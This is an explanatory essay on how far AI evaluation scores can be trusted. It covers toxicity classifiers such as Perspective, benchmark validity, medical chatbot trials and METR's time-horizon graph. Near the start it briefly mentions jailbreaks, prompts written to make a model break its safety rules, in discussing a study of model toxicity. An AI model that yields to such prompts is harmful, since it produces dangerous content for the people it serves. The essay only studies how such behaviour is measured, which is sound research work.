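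Rescoring solves the problem of dates, but it doesn't settle whether toxicity was the right thing to measure. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) uses Jigsaw's definition of a toxic comment to score language models' answers to *jailbreaks*, prompts written to make a model break its safety rules. It finds no substantial difference in toxicity between open and proprietary models. That may be true, but it is little evidence of how safe they are. Jigsaw's definition depends on whether a comment would make people leave a discussion, so politely worded instructions for making nerve gas would not count as toxic.

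### The same tool as filter and grader

Developers have also used Perspective to clean training data by scoring each document and dropping those above a threshold. If they then use Perspective to evaluate the finished model, the evaluation is circular. Suppose 40 documents in a collection are abusive. Perspective flags 30 of them, misses 10 sarcastic ones, and wrongly flags 30 harmless documents about gay people. A model trained on the rest learns a little sarcastic abuse and very little about gay people. The model still gets an excellent score, because Perspective can't detect the sarcasm and doesn't measure whether the model can write about gay people.

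In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), Welbl, Glaese and colleagues at DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, ran this experiment and added human raters. They trained the same language model four times on a large collection of web text, once without filtering and three times with increasingly strict filtering by Perspective. The last two columns give the share of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations scored above 0.5.

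| Documents removed | Documents kept | Non-toxic prompts | Toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 44% | 87% |
| Those scoring above 0.2 | 85% | 28% | 63% |
| Those scoring above 0.1 | 57% | 20% | 56% |
| Those scoring above 0.05 | 22% | 17% | 41% |

Human raters also found the filtered models less toxic, so the improvement was real. Across the methods the team tried, average human ratings mostly fell along with Perspective's scores, so the scores still had some value as a measure of toxicity despite the circularity.

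Low toxicity scores had become harder to interpret. The team also tried stronger combinations of methods, some of which cut the toxicity figure for non-toxic prompts to 1%. After strong interventions, human raters judged most continuations scoring above 0.75 to be non-toxic. Of the strictly filtered model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30% contained the word "gay". A developer who lowered the score further might have been teaching the model to avoid the subject.

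The filtering had drawbacks that the toxicity score didn't show. The strictest filter made the model about as bad at predicting text as an unfiltered model a third of its size. Prediction got worse for all kinds of text, but more so for text about women than about men, and for tweets in African-American English than for tweets in white-aligned English. Perspective scores also still differed between the dialects after filtering, with 22% of prompts in African-American English leading to a high-scoring continuation, compared with 14% of prompts in white-aligned English. Human raters found no such gap, though they saw only 100 samples for each combination of model and dialect.

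Welbl and colleagues acknowledged that toxicity classifiers applied to the output of language models are "operating outside their training domain and intended use case". Using the classifiers this way required new evidence, which the researchers collected from human raters.

Using a second classifier does not guarantee independence either. To avoid filtering and grading with the same tool, the team filtered the model's output with a different classifier, but trained that classifier on Civil Comments, a dataset that Jigsaw had used for a public competition. Classifiers trained on similar labels are likely to share some mistakes. Hartmann and colleagues describe the same loop in other work, where researchers use Perspective's scores as training labels and then grade the result with Perspective. They acknowledge that their evidence for how errors build up through these loops is qualitative.

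### Was it ever fit for this role?

Researchers had good reasons to choose Perspective. It was free and fast, it came to cover 18 languages, and Google's name gave it credibility. Jigsaw published more about its model than most companies do, including the finding that an early version scored "I am a gay man" as toxic. Jigsaw then ran a public competition to reduce that kind of bias.

Perspective also did better than most of its rivals on real posts. In *HateDay*, Tonneau, Liu and colleagues (2024) drew random samples totalling 240,000 tweets from all those posted on 21 September 2022, and had three people label each tweet. They compared Perspective's identity-attack score with openly available hate-speech models and two small general-purpose language models. They measured *average precision*, which is high when a model ranks hateful tweets above the rest. A random ranking would score about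 0.7%, the average share of tweets that were hateful. Perspective scored 10% in English and 38% in French, where the best open hate-speech models scored 9% and 16%. It did slightly worse than the best open models in German and much worse on tweets from Nigeria, where it scored 9% against 31%.

These results are much better than chance but still poor. Perspective's average precision was higher on English datasets compiled by academics (59%) and on a set of artificial test sentences (95%). A researcher who relied on either figure would have been far too confident in the scores for ordinary tweets.

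Other comparisons had mixed results. *HateCheckHIn* (2022) found Perspective more accurate than two other models on Hindi. In *Critical Perspectives*, Piedras, Rosenblatt and Wilkins (2023) compared Perspective with simple prompts to GPT-3, a general-purpose language model, and found troubling gaps in Perspective's performance, though on examples written to expose such gaps. Hanley and Durumeric (2025) trained an open model that beat Perspective on Civil Comments. Their model reproduces that dataset's labels better, but it may not recognise toxicity better elsewhere.

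Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective was "never fit for the central role it came to play". They are right if that role was to be a common standard across languages, subjects and years. Comparing results across years requires a fixed scale, but Jigsaw changed Perspective's scoring and did not always announce the changes. Greater accuracy wouldn't have fixed that. A single score also couldn't measure rudeness, hate speech, incivility and the safety of language models, because these are different things.

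Researchers used Perspective, the field's standard tool, for many separate purposes, and it was adequate for some of them. The DeepMind results support using it for rough comparisons between English-language models scored by the same version of Perspective, at least until the scores get very low. Hartmann and colleagues concede that they may have underrepresented the cases where Perspective worked well, and that its failures are so well documented partly because Jigsaw published so much.

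If Perspective was the best tool available, researchers had a reason to choose it over its rivals, but that didn't make its scores trustworthy. Even without a better classifier, they could have checked how far to trust the scores by having people label a sample of their own texts, as Hede and colleagues did with 219 snippets.

### The shutdown

Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives 31 December 2026 as the service's last day. It attributes the closure to advances in AI and falling demand for a standalone tool, and offers users no direct help in moving to another one. After that date nobody will be able to repeat Pozzobon and colleagues' check or use Perspective to score a new model for comparison with old ones. Hartmann and colleagues have saved scores for 5.9 million texts from 77 datasets, which provide a reference for one late version of Perspective.

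Researchers went on using it after the announcement. Singh, Mondal and Menczer (2026) scored posts from the 2024 American presidential election with it in a paper dated May 2026. Jigsaw's definition will last longer than the service. *Political Elites in the Attention Economy* (2024) measures legislators' incivility with Detoxify, an open model trained on data from Jigsaw's competitions, and reasons from Jigsaw's definition that it would be "reasonable to assume" that such a classifier can recognise incivility. (Its authors did at least set their threshold by labelling posts by hand.)

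A 2026 version of *Elite political incivility is rising across democracies* (2025) instead uses a date-stamped version of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to score incivility on a written scale from 0 (civil) to 3. Its instructions tell the model to judge a politician's manner and ignore whether the claim is true. Other researchers can therefore see what the study meant to measure and which model did the scoring, and they can repeat the measurement as long as OpenAI keeps that version available.

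## What can a benchmark score support?

A low score on RealToxicityPrompts doesn't show that a language model is safe. Most benchmarks have the same problem, because a score covers a particular set of tasks and people usually want to know about something wider.

### From narrow contests to general ability

Benchmarks in AI began partly as a response to exaggerated claims. In 1966 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave a group of students one summer to build a large part of an artificial visual system. Researchers kept failing to deliver on such ambitious promises, and DARPA, the US defence research agency that paid for much of the work, had trouble telling whether the field was making progress. In the late 1980s the agency adopted what became known as the common task framework. Researchers received public data for a narrow problem, such as transcribing speech, and a referee scored their programs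 on data they hadn't seen.

Later benchmarks had broader aims. In *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark*, Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) criticised two of them: ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and GLUE, a set of English-language tests that its creators presented as an evaluation of general language understanding. The paper's title comes from a *Sesame Street* book about a museum that is supposed to hold everything in the whole wide world. The museum has a room for carrots and a door marked "Everything Else" that leads outside.

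About 45% of ImageNet's photographs came from the United States and only about 1% each from China and India. GLUE's tasks were also an odd assortment. Its creators informally asked colleagues for ideas, received 30 proposals, and kept eight or nine after dropping those with licensing problems, awkward formats or too little room for improvement. Yet in 2021 Microsoft described beating the human score on SuperGLUE, GLUE's successor, as "an important milestone toward general AI".

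Raji and colleagues conclude that no dataset can measure general ability, and that adding more tasks won't help. They would keep benchmarks for well-defined tasks and study broader abilities by other means, such as audits and error analysis. A finite sample can support a general claim if it is drawn at random from a known population, which is how a poll of 1,000 voters can describe millions of people. GLUE's tasks weren't drawn from a known population of language tasks, and this is a more serious problem than their limited number.

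### A score plus assumptions

The philosophers Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, which they revised in 2026, are more permissive. They adapt Kane's approach to educational tests and argue that a score can support quite broad conclusions, as long as people state what they are assuming and find evidence for it. In symbols,

M(F) ∧ A → I

Here M(F) is the measured performance of a set of models F, A is the assumptions, and I is the inference that follows from both. Wider inferences need more assumptions. Freiesleben and Zezulka describe five kinds.

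| Inference | Conclusion | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation | The model would score about the same on new data of the same kind | The test data are independent of the model, are independent draws from one population, and are numerous enough |
| Extrapolation | It would score about the same on other relevant benchmarks | Performance holds up on related problems and data; scores on one metric are informative about scores on others |
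| Conceptualisation | It is this good at the task itself | The test problem captures the task; the data represent the task's categories; the metric reflects success |
| Predictability | No model could do much better | The models are varied and the dataset is large; the data include the relevant variables |
| Decision | People should act on the score in a certain way | The rule for acting reflects costs and benefits, is fair across groups, and has no harmful wider effects |

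Generalisation is mostly a matter of statistics. The error that a benchmark reports is an average over its n test items,

R̂(f) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ)

where ℓ measures how far the model's answer f(xᵢ) is from the correct answer yᵢ. This average is an estimate of the error to expect on new items from the same source. Its precision depends on n. If a model gets 80 of 100 questions right, its long-run accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 72% to 88%. If it gets 800 of 1,000 right, the range shrinks to roughly 77.5% to 82.5%.

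Researchers can check an extrapolation by trying the model on other benchmarks. Checking a conceptualisation depends more on argument. A child's score on one spelling test may predict their scores on every other spelling test and still be a poor measure of how well they write. Predictability concerns what people are trying to predict, and not every decision depends on it. For example, a hospital can choose a good model without knowing whether a better one is possible.

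The conditions are sufficient, but weaker ones are sometimes enough. When there isn't enough evidence for a condition, Freiesleben and Zezulka recommend drawing a narrower conclusion, as they do in two cases.

### Does ImageNet show progress in image classification?

Entrants in the annual ImageNet challenge wrote programs to sort photographs into 1,000 classes. The best error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 3.57% in 2015, and researchers took this as progress in image classification generally.

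Researchers had used the same test images for years and might have adapted their models to them. In 2019 Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by the same procedure. Models did about 11% to 14% worse on the new photographs, but their ranking stayed the same. The drop was smaller for newer models, which would not be expected if adaptation were the cause, so Recht's team attributed it to subtle differences between the two collections.

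Simon Kornblith and colleagues tested 16 ImageNet models on other image-classification tasks and found that they ranked almost the same as on ImageNet. A model's level of accuracy transfers badly, however, and can drop sharply when images are slightly corrupted.

ImageNet's scoring also has a flaw. About a fifth of the images have more than one plausible label, but only one counts as correct. To compensate, the challenge allowed five guesses per image. Suppose the picture shows a miniature schnauzer sitting in a street. A model that guesses "miniature schnauzer", "tiger", "pirate", "shovel" and "fan" gets full marks. A model that guesses two other breeds of schnauzer, an Irish terrier, a mailbox and a street sign gets nothing, although all five guesses are sensible.

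Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are good evidence of which models classify images better, but not of how often those models will be wrong. A ranking is enough for tracking progress. A factory that wants to spot damaged parts can use the ranking to decide which model to try first, but it has to measure the error rate on its own photographs.

### Does the Fragile Families Challenge show that lives are unpredictable?

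The Fragile Families Challenge of 2017 used a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families for 15 years. Researchers submitted 160 models to predict six outcomes when the child was 15, including school grades and whether the household had suffered material hardship. The organisers scored them by

R² = 1 − (squared error of the model) / (squared error of always guessing the average)

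A perfect model scores 1, and one no better than guessing the average scores 0. The best scores were 0.23 for hardship, 0.19 for grades and 0.03 for layoffs. A score of 0.19 means the squared error is 19% lower than from guessing the average, which makes the typical error only about a tenth smaller (√0.81 = 0.9).

It is tempting to conclude that nobody can predict how a life will turn out. The generalisation is sound, because the test data weren't public and no entrant could have tuned a model to them. When researchers resampled the test data, the winner for grades changed more than half the time, but this hardly matters when every model did badly. (With ImageNet the ranking was reliable and the error rates weren't.)

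The wider inferences have less support. A later study reached 0.53 on the same scale for the hourly wages of people in their 40s, whose lives are usually more settled than a teenager's. The families in the challenge were also poorer and faced more uncertainty than most American families. The models had only 4,242 families to learn from, but 12,942 variables.

The survey had also missed some influences on the children's grades. Ian Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 40 of the children and their families, concentrating on teenagers whose grades the models had predicted badly. One girl had done better than predicted thanks to a strong social network outside her immediate family, which the survey hadn't recorded. In other cases the cause was an event after the survey interviews.

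Freiesleben and Zezulka therefore conclude only that predictions of individual outcomes are likely to be poor with the data usually available, especially for young and marginalised people. That is a good reason for a government to hesitate before using such predictions to allocate help, even if lives are predictable in principle.

### Do language-model benchmarks measure what their names suggest?

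An image-classification benchmark consists of images to classify, but people who test language models often want to measure something more abstract, such as reasoning or safety, and have to choose tasks to stand in for it. For example, GSM8K is supposed to measure multi-step mathematical reasoning. It uses grade-school word problems, and an answer counts only if it exactly matches the correct one.

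In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 specialists reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Of the benchmark papers, 78.2% defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. At least 27% took some of their questions from convenient sources, which can make a test easier in ways its builders didn't intend. For instance, questions reused from a mathematics exam that forbids calculators have numbers that keep the arithmetic simple.

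Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark measured its construct, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Without such estimates or tests, a reader can't tell whether a two-point lead is due to chance. The percentages are approximate because reviewers agreed only moderately when two of them coded the same paper. A benchmark with no published evidence may still be good, but people who trust its name have no published evidence that it is.

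Psychologists have an old method for getting such evidence. Two tests of the same construct should rank people in similar orders (*convergent validity*), and tests of different constructs should agree less (*discriminant validity*). Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) applied this method to AI in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or were too sensitive to formatting, then compared the rankings on the other 48 using rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.

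Safety benchmarks often disagreed with others meant to measure the same thing. Many of the correlations were close to zero or negative for bias, for refusing harmful requests and for detecting unsafe content. Desai and colleagues don't take this as proof of bad design, because bias may be several different things. If so, a good score on one bias benchmark can't support the claim that a model is unbiased.

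Among capability benchmarks, reasoning benchmarks agreed with knowledge benchmarks about as well as with each other, so the scores give little reason to treat reasoning and knowledge as separate abilities. Using the same scoring method predicted how similarly two benchmarks ranked models about twice as strongly as sharing a concept did (coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138).

BBQ is called a benchmark for social bias, but its accuracy score may also reflect how well a model reasons. One question says that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that the question can't be answered. A model that picks John may be biased, or it may just reason badly. Desai and colleagues found that BBQ accuracy agreed more closely with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks. BBQ accuracy is often the only bias result companies report for a new model,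 so an apparent reduction in bias from one model to the next may reflect only better reasoning.

### Could one score measure a general ability?

Defenders of capability benchmarks can also point to the overlap between them. If models that do well on one test do well on nearly all the others, even a haphazard collection of tests may measure something general.

In *One Capability or Many?*, Zhu (2026) analysed a public leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, using the 96 configurations (each a model at a particular reasoning or effort setting) that had scores on all 12 benchmarks under study. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. Zhu then used factor analysis, which looks for a few hidden quantities that could explain many correlated scores. The largest factor accounted for 74.5% of the variation that the benchmarks shared. In an earlier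 study of 591 models on 12 tests, David Ilić and Gilles Gignac found an average correlation of 0.73.

This weakens Raji and colleagues' argument, because an arbitrary choice of tests matters less if most other choices would have ranked the models in much the same order. The correlations support extrapolating a ranking from some benchmarks to similar ones. In Zhu's data, models' averages on eleven benchmarks explained 77% of the variation in their scores on a held-out economic benchmark.

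Some of the agreement comes from comparing old models with new ones. Among children aged 5 to 15, shoe size and vocabulary are strongly correlated because both increase with age, but shoe size does little to predict which ten-year-old knows the most words. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in Zhu's main factor. When Zhu adjusted every score for date, that factor's share fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though with so few configurations the true change could range from a small rise to a fall of 33 points. The trend is real, since newer models are more capable. But a buyer choosing between two models released in the same month may learn less from a general index than a correlation of 0.79 suggests.

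A correlation also doesn't show whether any model is good enough, because all twelve benchmarks could rank one model above another when neither is fit for the buyer's purpose. The correlation covers only the kinds of things the leaderboard tests.

Zhu also examined whether the four "economic" benchmarks, which stand in for paid professional work and tasks involving several steps and tools, measure anything distinctive. Two tests gave different answers:

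- The *structural* test looked for a separate factor behind the economic benchmarks after adjusting for release date. It found none. Only one factor stood out from what random data would produce.
- The *predictive* test hid one economic benchmark at a time and predicted its scores from the other eleven. Three factors explained 81% of the variation, compared with 77% for the simple average.

Both can be right, because with 96 configurations a second factor has to be fairly strong to stand out from noise, while a small improvement in prediction is easier to detect. The improvement appeared with linear models, which fitted best, but reversed with models based on decision trees. Using three factors also improved predictions of the other eight benchmarks, so the result doesn't show that the economic benchmarks measure a special economic ability. It does support publishing the scores separately,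 because an average loses some information.

### From a licensing exam to advice for patients

Language models now get almost perfect scores on medical licensing exams, and the best rival or beat doctors on hard diagnostic tasks, according to *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026). Suppose a company cites an exam score as evidence that its chatbot is safe to advise patients. In Freiesleben and Zezulka's terms, it assumes at least the following.

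1. **Generalisation:** The chatbot would do as well on new exam questions, and didn't learn the answers to these ones in training.
2. **Extrapolation:** It would do as well on other kinds of medical question, including how urgently someone needs care.
3. **Conceptualisation:** Answering a fully described question is close enough to advising a patient, who may leave out a symptom or misunderstand the reply.
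4. **Decision:** Patients are better off with the chatbot than with what they would otherwise use, no group is worse off, and health services can cope with the patients it sends them.

Andrew Bean, who led the review of 445 benchmarks, also led an experiment that tests several of these assumptions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 people in the UK and asked each to imagine being in up to two of ten medical scenarios. Participants had to name the conditions they thought relevant and choose one of five levels of care, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Three doctors had agreed on the right level of care, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned people to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or, in the control group, whatever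 they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website.

They also gave the scenarios directly to the models, and ran a version in which another language model played the patient.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| Simulated patients using the models | 60.7% | 57.3% |
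| People using the models | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

People in the control group were no worse at choosing a level of care than those with a chatbot, and had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

The extrapolation was already weak before any patient was involved, because the models nearly always recognised the condition but chose the right level of care only a little more than half the time. The conceptualisation then failed in two places. First, when people described the scenario themselves, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66% to 73% of conversations. In 16 of 30 transcripts examined, the user's first message left out information the model needed. Second, users missed many of the correct suggestions. The models offered an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of them correct, and users were not very good at picking out the right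 ones.

High scores on exam questions did not mean that people using the models would do well. The team tested the models on 236 questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark built from medical licensing exams. The models mostly passed, but in several cases a model scored above 80% while people using it scored below 20%. Tests with simulated patients were little better at predicting real people's results. When the task was to name conditions, simulated patients and real people did well in different scenarios.

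The participants were not ill, and the experiment took place in 2024 with models far behind today's. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but say it is unclear whether people using them would do better too. The team writes in Gavi's *Why AI health chatbots won't make you better at diagnosing yourself* that studies of newer versions in triage suggest the same problems remain.

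In February 2026 Ashwin Ramaswamy and colleagues published a test of OpenAI's ChatGPT Health on 60 clinical scenarios. ChatGPT Health underestimated the urgency of more than half of the emergencies, according to MedBound Times' *ChatGPT Health Missed Over Half of Medical Emergencies in AI Triage Test*. Advisory Board (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the product is designed for people to ask follow-up questions and add context, not to give a single response to a scenario. That criticism of the test is fair, and it applies equally to licensing exams, where the model also answers once without follow-up.

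Narrower claims have better support. *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026) reports an experiment, offered to 5,960 American adults, that compared a minimally instructed chatbot to two versions designed to help people prepare for a doctor's appointment. Clinicians judged the specialised versions more comprehensive and about as safe, and people who used those versions more often felt prepared. These results support using them for preparation, though people who feel prepared may not get better care.

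In another study, a Google chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients while physicians watched. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that the physicians never had to stop a conversation on preset safety grounds, although they corrected or added to as many as six. The study tested the chatbot only with a physician watching and had no comparison group.

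Deciding to let a chatbot advise patients unsupervised requires evidence of what those patients do next and how they fare. Some purpose-built tools have such evidence. Cheng (2026), on the medical news site 2 Minute Medicine, summarises a study in which people used health services more appropriately after using an AI symptom checker. But the systematic review *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care* found only four studies to include, all of which tested systems that follow fixed rules rather than language models.

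## How far can METR's time-horizon graph be extended?

Most benchmark scores are percentages, which are hard to interpret outside the test. METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, instead reports its results in hours of human work. Its best-known graph plots this measure, called the *time horizon*, against each model's release date and shows it growing exponentially.

The graph has become influential well beyond software testing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, called METR's test the best available for extrapolating to very capable AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) says the graph helped start a campaign to slow AI development.

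### From test results to hours

Kwa and colleagues (2025) at METR introduced the measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*. Until the autumn of 2026, METR used a version with 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest tasks take a person about a second, and the longest take more than 20 hours. METR finds a model's horizon in four steps.

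1. Skilled professionals do each task as fast as they can. The task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so times of 1 hour and 4 hours give a length of 2 hours. For 29% of the tasks METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.
2. The AI model attempts each task several times, and a program marks every attempt as a pass or a fail.
3. METR fits a logistic (S-shaped) curve that relates the model's chance of success to the logarithm of the task's length.
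4. The horizon is the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

where t is the length of the task, h is the horizon, and β is the slope, which sets how quickly success falls each time the task doubles in length. If t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is 1/2. For an invented model with a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives:

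| Length of task for a person | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 30 minutes | 86% |
| 1 hour | 77% |
| 2 hours | 65% |
| 4 hours | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% |
| 16 hours | 23% |

METR also publishes an 80% horizon. Setting P to 0.8 makes β(log₂ h − log₂ t) equal to ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by β, which is 0.6, gives about 2.31, and 4 hours halved 2.31 times is about 48 minutes. The invented model's horizon is therefore 4 hours at 50% success and about 48 minutes at 80%.

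A model with a 50% chance of success at a given task length can still consistently succeed or fail at individual tasks of that length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

### Readings that METR rejects

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where it publishes the graph, warns against several readings. One of the original paper's main authors added more in a separate METR note. On their account, the horizon is not:

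- How long an AI can work alone. The hours measure how difficult a task is for people, and a model that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person would.
- The length of any job it can do. The horizon applies to tasks like those in the test, which come with complete instructions and a clear standard of success. The professionals METR timed were also new to each project, like a freelancer on the first day. Someone who knows the code well gets more done in two hours.
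- The share of work it can automate. Most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can score. Nor does doubling the horizon double the amount of automation. A model that needs help half as often may fail in more complicated ways, and each failure then takes a person longer to fix.

A 4-hour horizon doesn't mean that people can safely hand over every software task shorter than 4 hours. The note's author points out that some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. For the invented model, the formula gives a 98% horizon of under 3 minutes, and even this figure would be a guess. Measuring a 99% horizon would take about 300 very varied tasks in each range of task lengths, more than METR had in total.

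### Other kinds of work

METR has tried the same method in other fields. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software. Horizons for visual computer use, in which a model operates a computer by looking at the screen, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because the models see poorly. A model with a 4-hour horizon in software might therefore have a horizon of only 2 to 6 minutes in visual computer use. The note's author estimates that Claude 4.5 Sonnet's horizon for making coffee in the real world is about 2 minutes. METR found similar exponential growth across the fields it examined, so the growth trend generalized much better than the horizon lengths.

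How long a task takes a human doesn't always predict how hard it is for a model. OpenAI tested models on SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of paid freelance software jobs, and found no correlation between a job's pay and how often models succeeded at it. Better-paid jobs presumably take longer, so models should have succeeded at them less often. The note's author still doesn't know why they didn't.

Measured performance also depends on how the work is graded. In follow-up work, METR found that models did substantially worse when it judged their work as a whole than when it used automated tests. Code can pass its tests and still be badly organised or break a project's conventions. The blog post *Review Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* cites another METR follow-up, which found that about half of the code changes that passed the tests on SWE-bench, a coding benchmark, were not good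 enough for the projects' maintainers to accept.

One reason to expect this gap to last is that tasks a program can mark can also be used for training, and AI companies train their models on enormous numbers of them. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that progress had sped up on three metrics, concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in the same way on work whose results are harder to check.

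METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), tests some work of that kind by adding much longer and more open-ended tasks. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

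The models did worse on tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did less well than people. Two tasks are a small sample, and plenty of capable people would also fail to design a test that METR would want to use. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a model with a week-long horizon in software can do a week of research planning.

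### How precise is one model's horizon?

METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, released in late 2025, at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. The test had few very long tasks and none over 30 hours, so few tasks remained that the best models couldn't do. In May 2026 METR began marking measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with that set of tasks.

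At this end of the scale, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the choice of tasks. In a later research note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's horizon without the roughly 15% of tasks that are public, and it dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the difference came from a handful of machine-learning research tasks on which the model had done very well. Anthropic, which makes the model, told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks.

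Better results can also lower a model's 50% horizon. In the note, altering the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes lowered its 50% horizon from 12 hours to 9. In the real data, the model had failed a few very easy tasks, and a logistic curve can fit such failures only by being shallow. A shallow curve also declines slowly among the long tasks, so it crosses 50% later. Removing the easy failures made the curve steeper and almost doubled the 80% horizon, to more than 2 hours.

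The human times are uncertain too. The same note estimates that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length. Some of the tasks recorded as longest are probably there because the person timed was slow or an expert overestimated the time, which inflates the horizons of the best models. Correcting for this might lower those horizons by about 30%, but the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

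A different correction raises the horizons. METR averages only the times of people who completed a task, but a task that defeats some professionals is probably longer than those times suggest. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), posted on the forum LessWrong on 29 November, took the failed attempts into account, which raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. METR leaves these attempts out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. So it isn't clear whether METR's figures for the best models are too high or too low.

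### Why the growth rate holds up better

An error that changes every model's measured horizon by the same factor shifts the level of the graph but not its slope. Suppose three successive models have measured horizons of 1, 2 and 4 hours, each double the true value. The true horizons are then half an hour, 1 hour and 2 hours, which double just as fast.

Most of the known errors are roughly like this, or else small compared with the growth. The horizon has risen from seconds to many hours since 2019, so whether GPT-2's horizon was half a second or 3 seconds hardly affects the long-run trend. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through the calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical spread between people would move every horizon up or down by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.

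An error can distort the slope if it grows with the length of the task. ErnestScribbler points out that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which only METR has the data to check. Their fast times would make long tasks look shorter than they are for an ordinary professional, so the true growth would be faster than the graph shows. Most of the longest tasks have estimated lengths, and Tom Cunningham of METR worries that if the estimates are consistently too high, the graph exaggerates how much progress sped up in 2025. The original paper's doubling time of seven months, which covers 2019 to early 2025, is therefore more reliable than the recent figures of about four months.

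Nguyen and Fithian examined a different assumption behind METR's curve, that each doubling in the time a task takes humans is the same increase in difficulty for an AI. They reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and 26 models using a flexible curve instead of a straight line, and let tasks of equal length differ in difficulty. Their model predicted results on held-out tasks better than the original. In it, human time is a very weak predictor of difficulty for an AI between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

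This is evidence against treating equal distances on the graph as equal gains in ability, though it doesn't alter the finding that horizons have grown exponentially, which Nguyen and Fithian say they don't challenge. In *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* (2026), Gregory Lewis argues more generally that no known scale of AI capability works like degrees Celsius, where one more unit always means the same amount, so whether capability is "growing exponentially" depends on what somebody chose to plot. Lewis is right about capability, but someone who wants to know only when models will manage week-long software tasks can still use the graph, because both the question and the axis are in human time.

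### Drawing the line further

The original paper extended its trend to predict that models would reach a horizon of one month, or 167 working hours, in 2030. Even a large error in the measured horizons has a limited effect on such a date if it scales them all equally. If every horizon were ten times too high, models would be 3.3 doublings behind where they seem to be, which would delay the date by about two years at seven months per doubling.

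The doubling time matters more. Going from a 40-hour horizon to a one-month horizon (167 hours) takes about two doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, models would reach a one-month horizon by about the middle of 2027.

Extending the line has worked well over short periods, and forecasters have erred mainly by assuming too slow a rate. In January 2026 Cotra predicted that the longest time horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with a 20% chance that it would exceed roughly 40. The long-run trend alone implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Opus 4.6 came out within weeks, and by March Cotra thought her forecast was much too conservative. If the best models can now do tasks that take a working week, they have reached the top of her range, although METR has changed the tasks since then.

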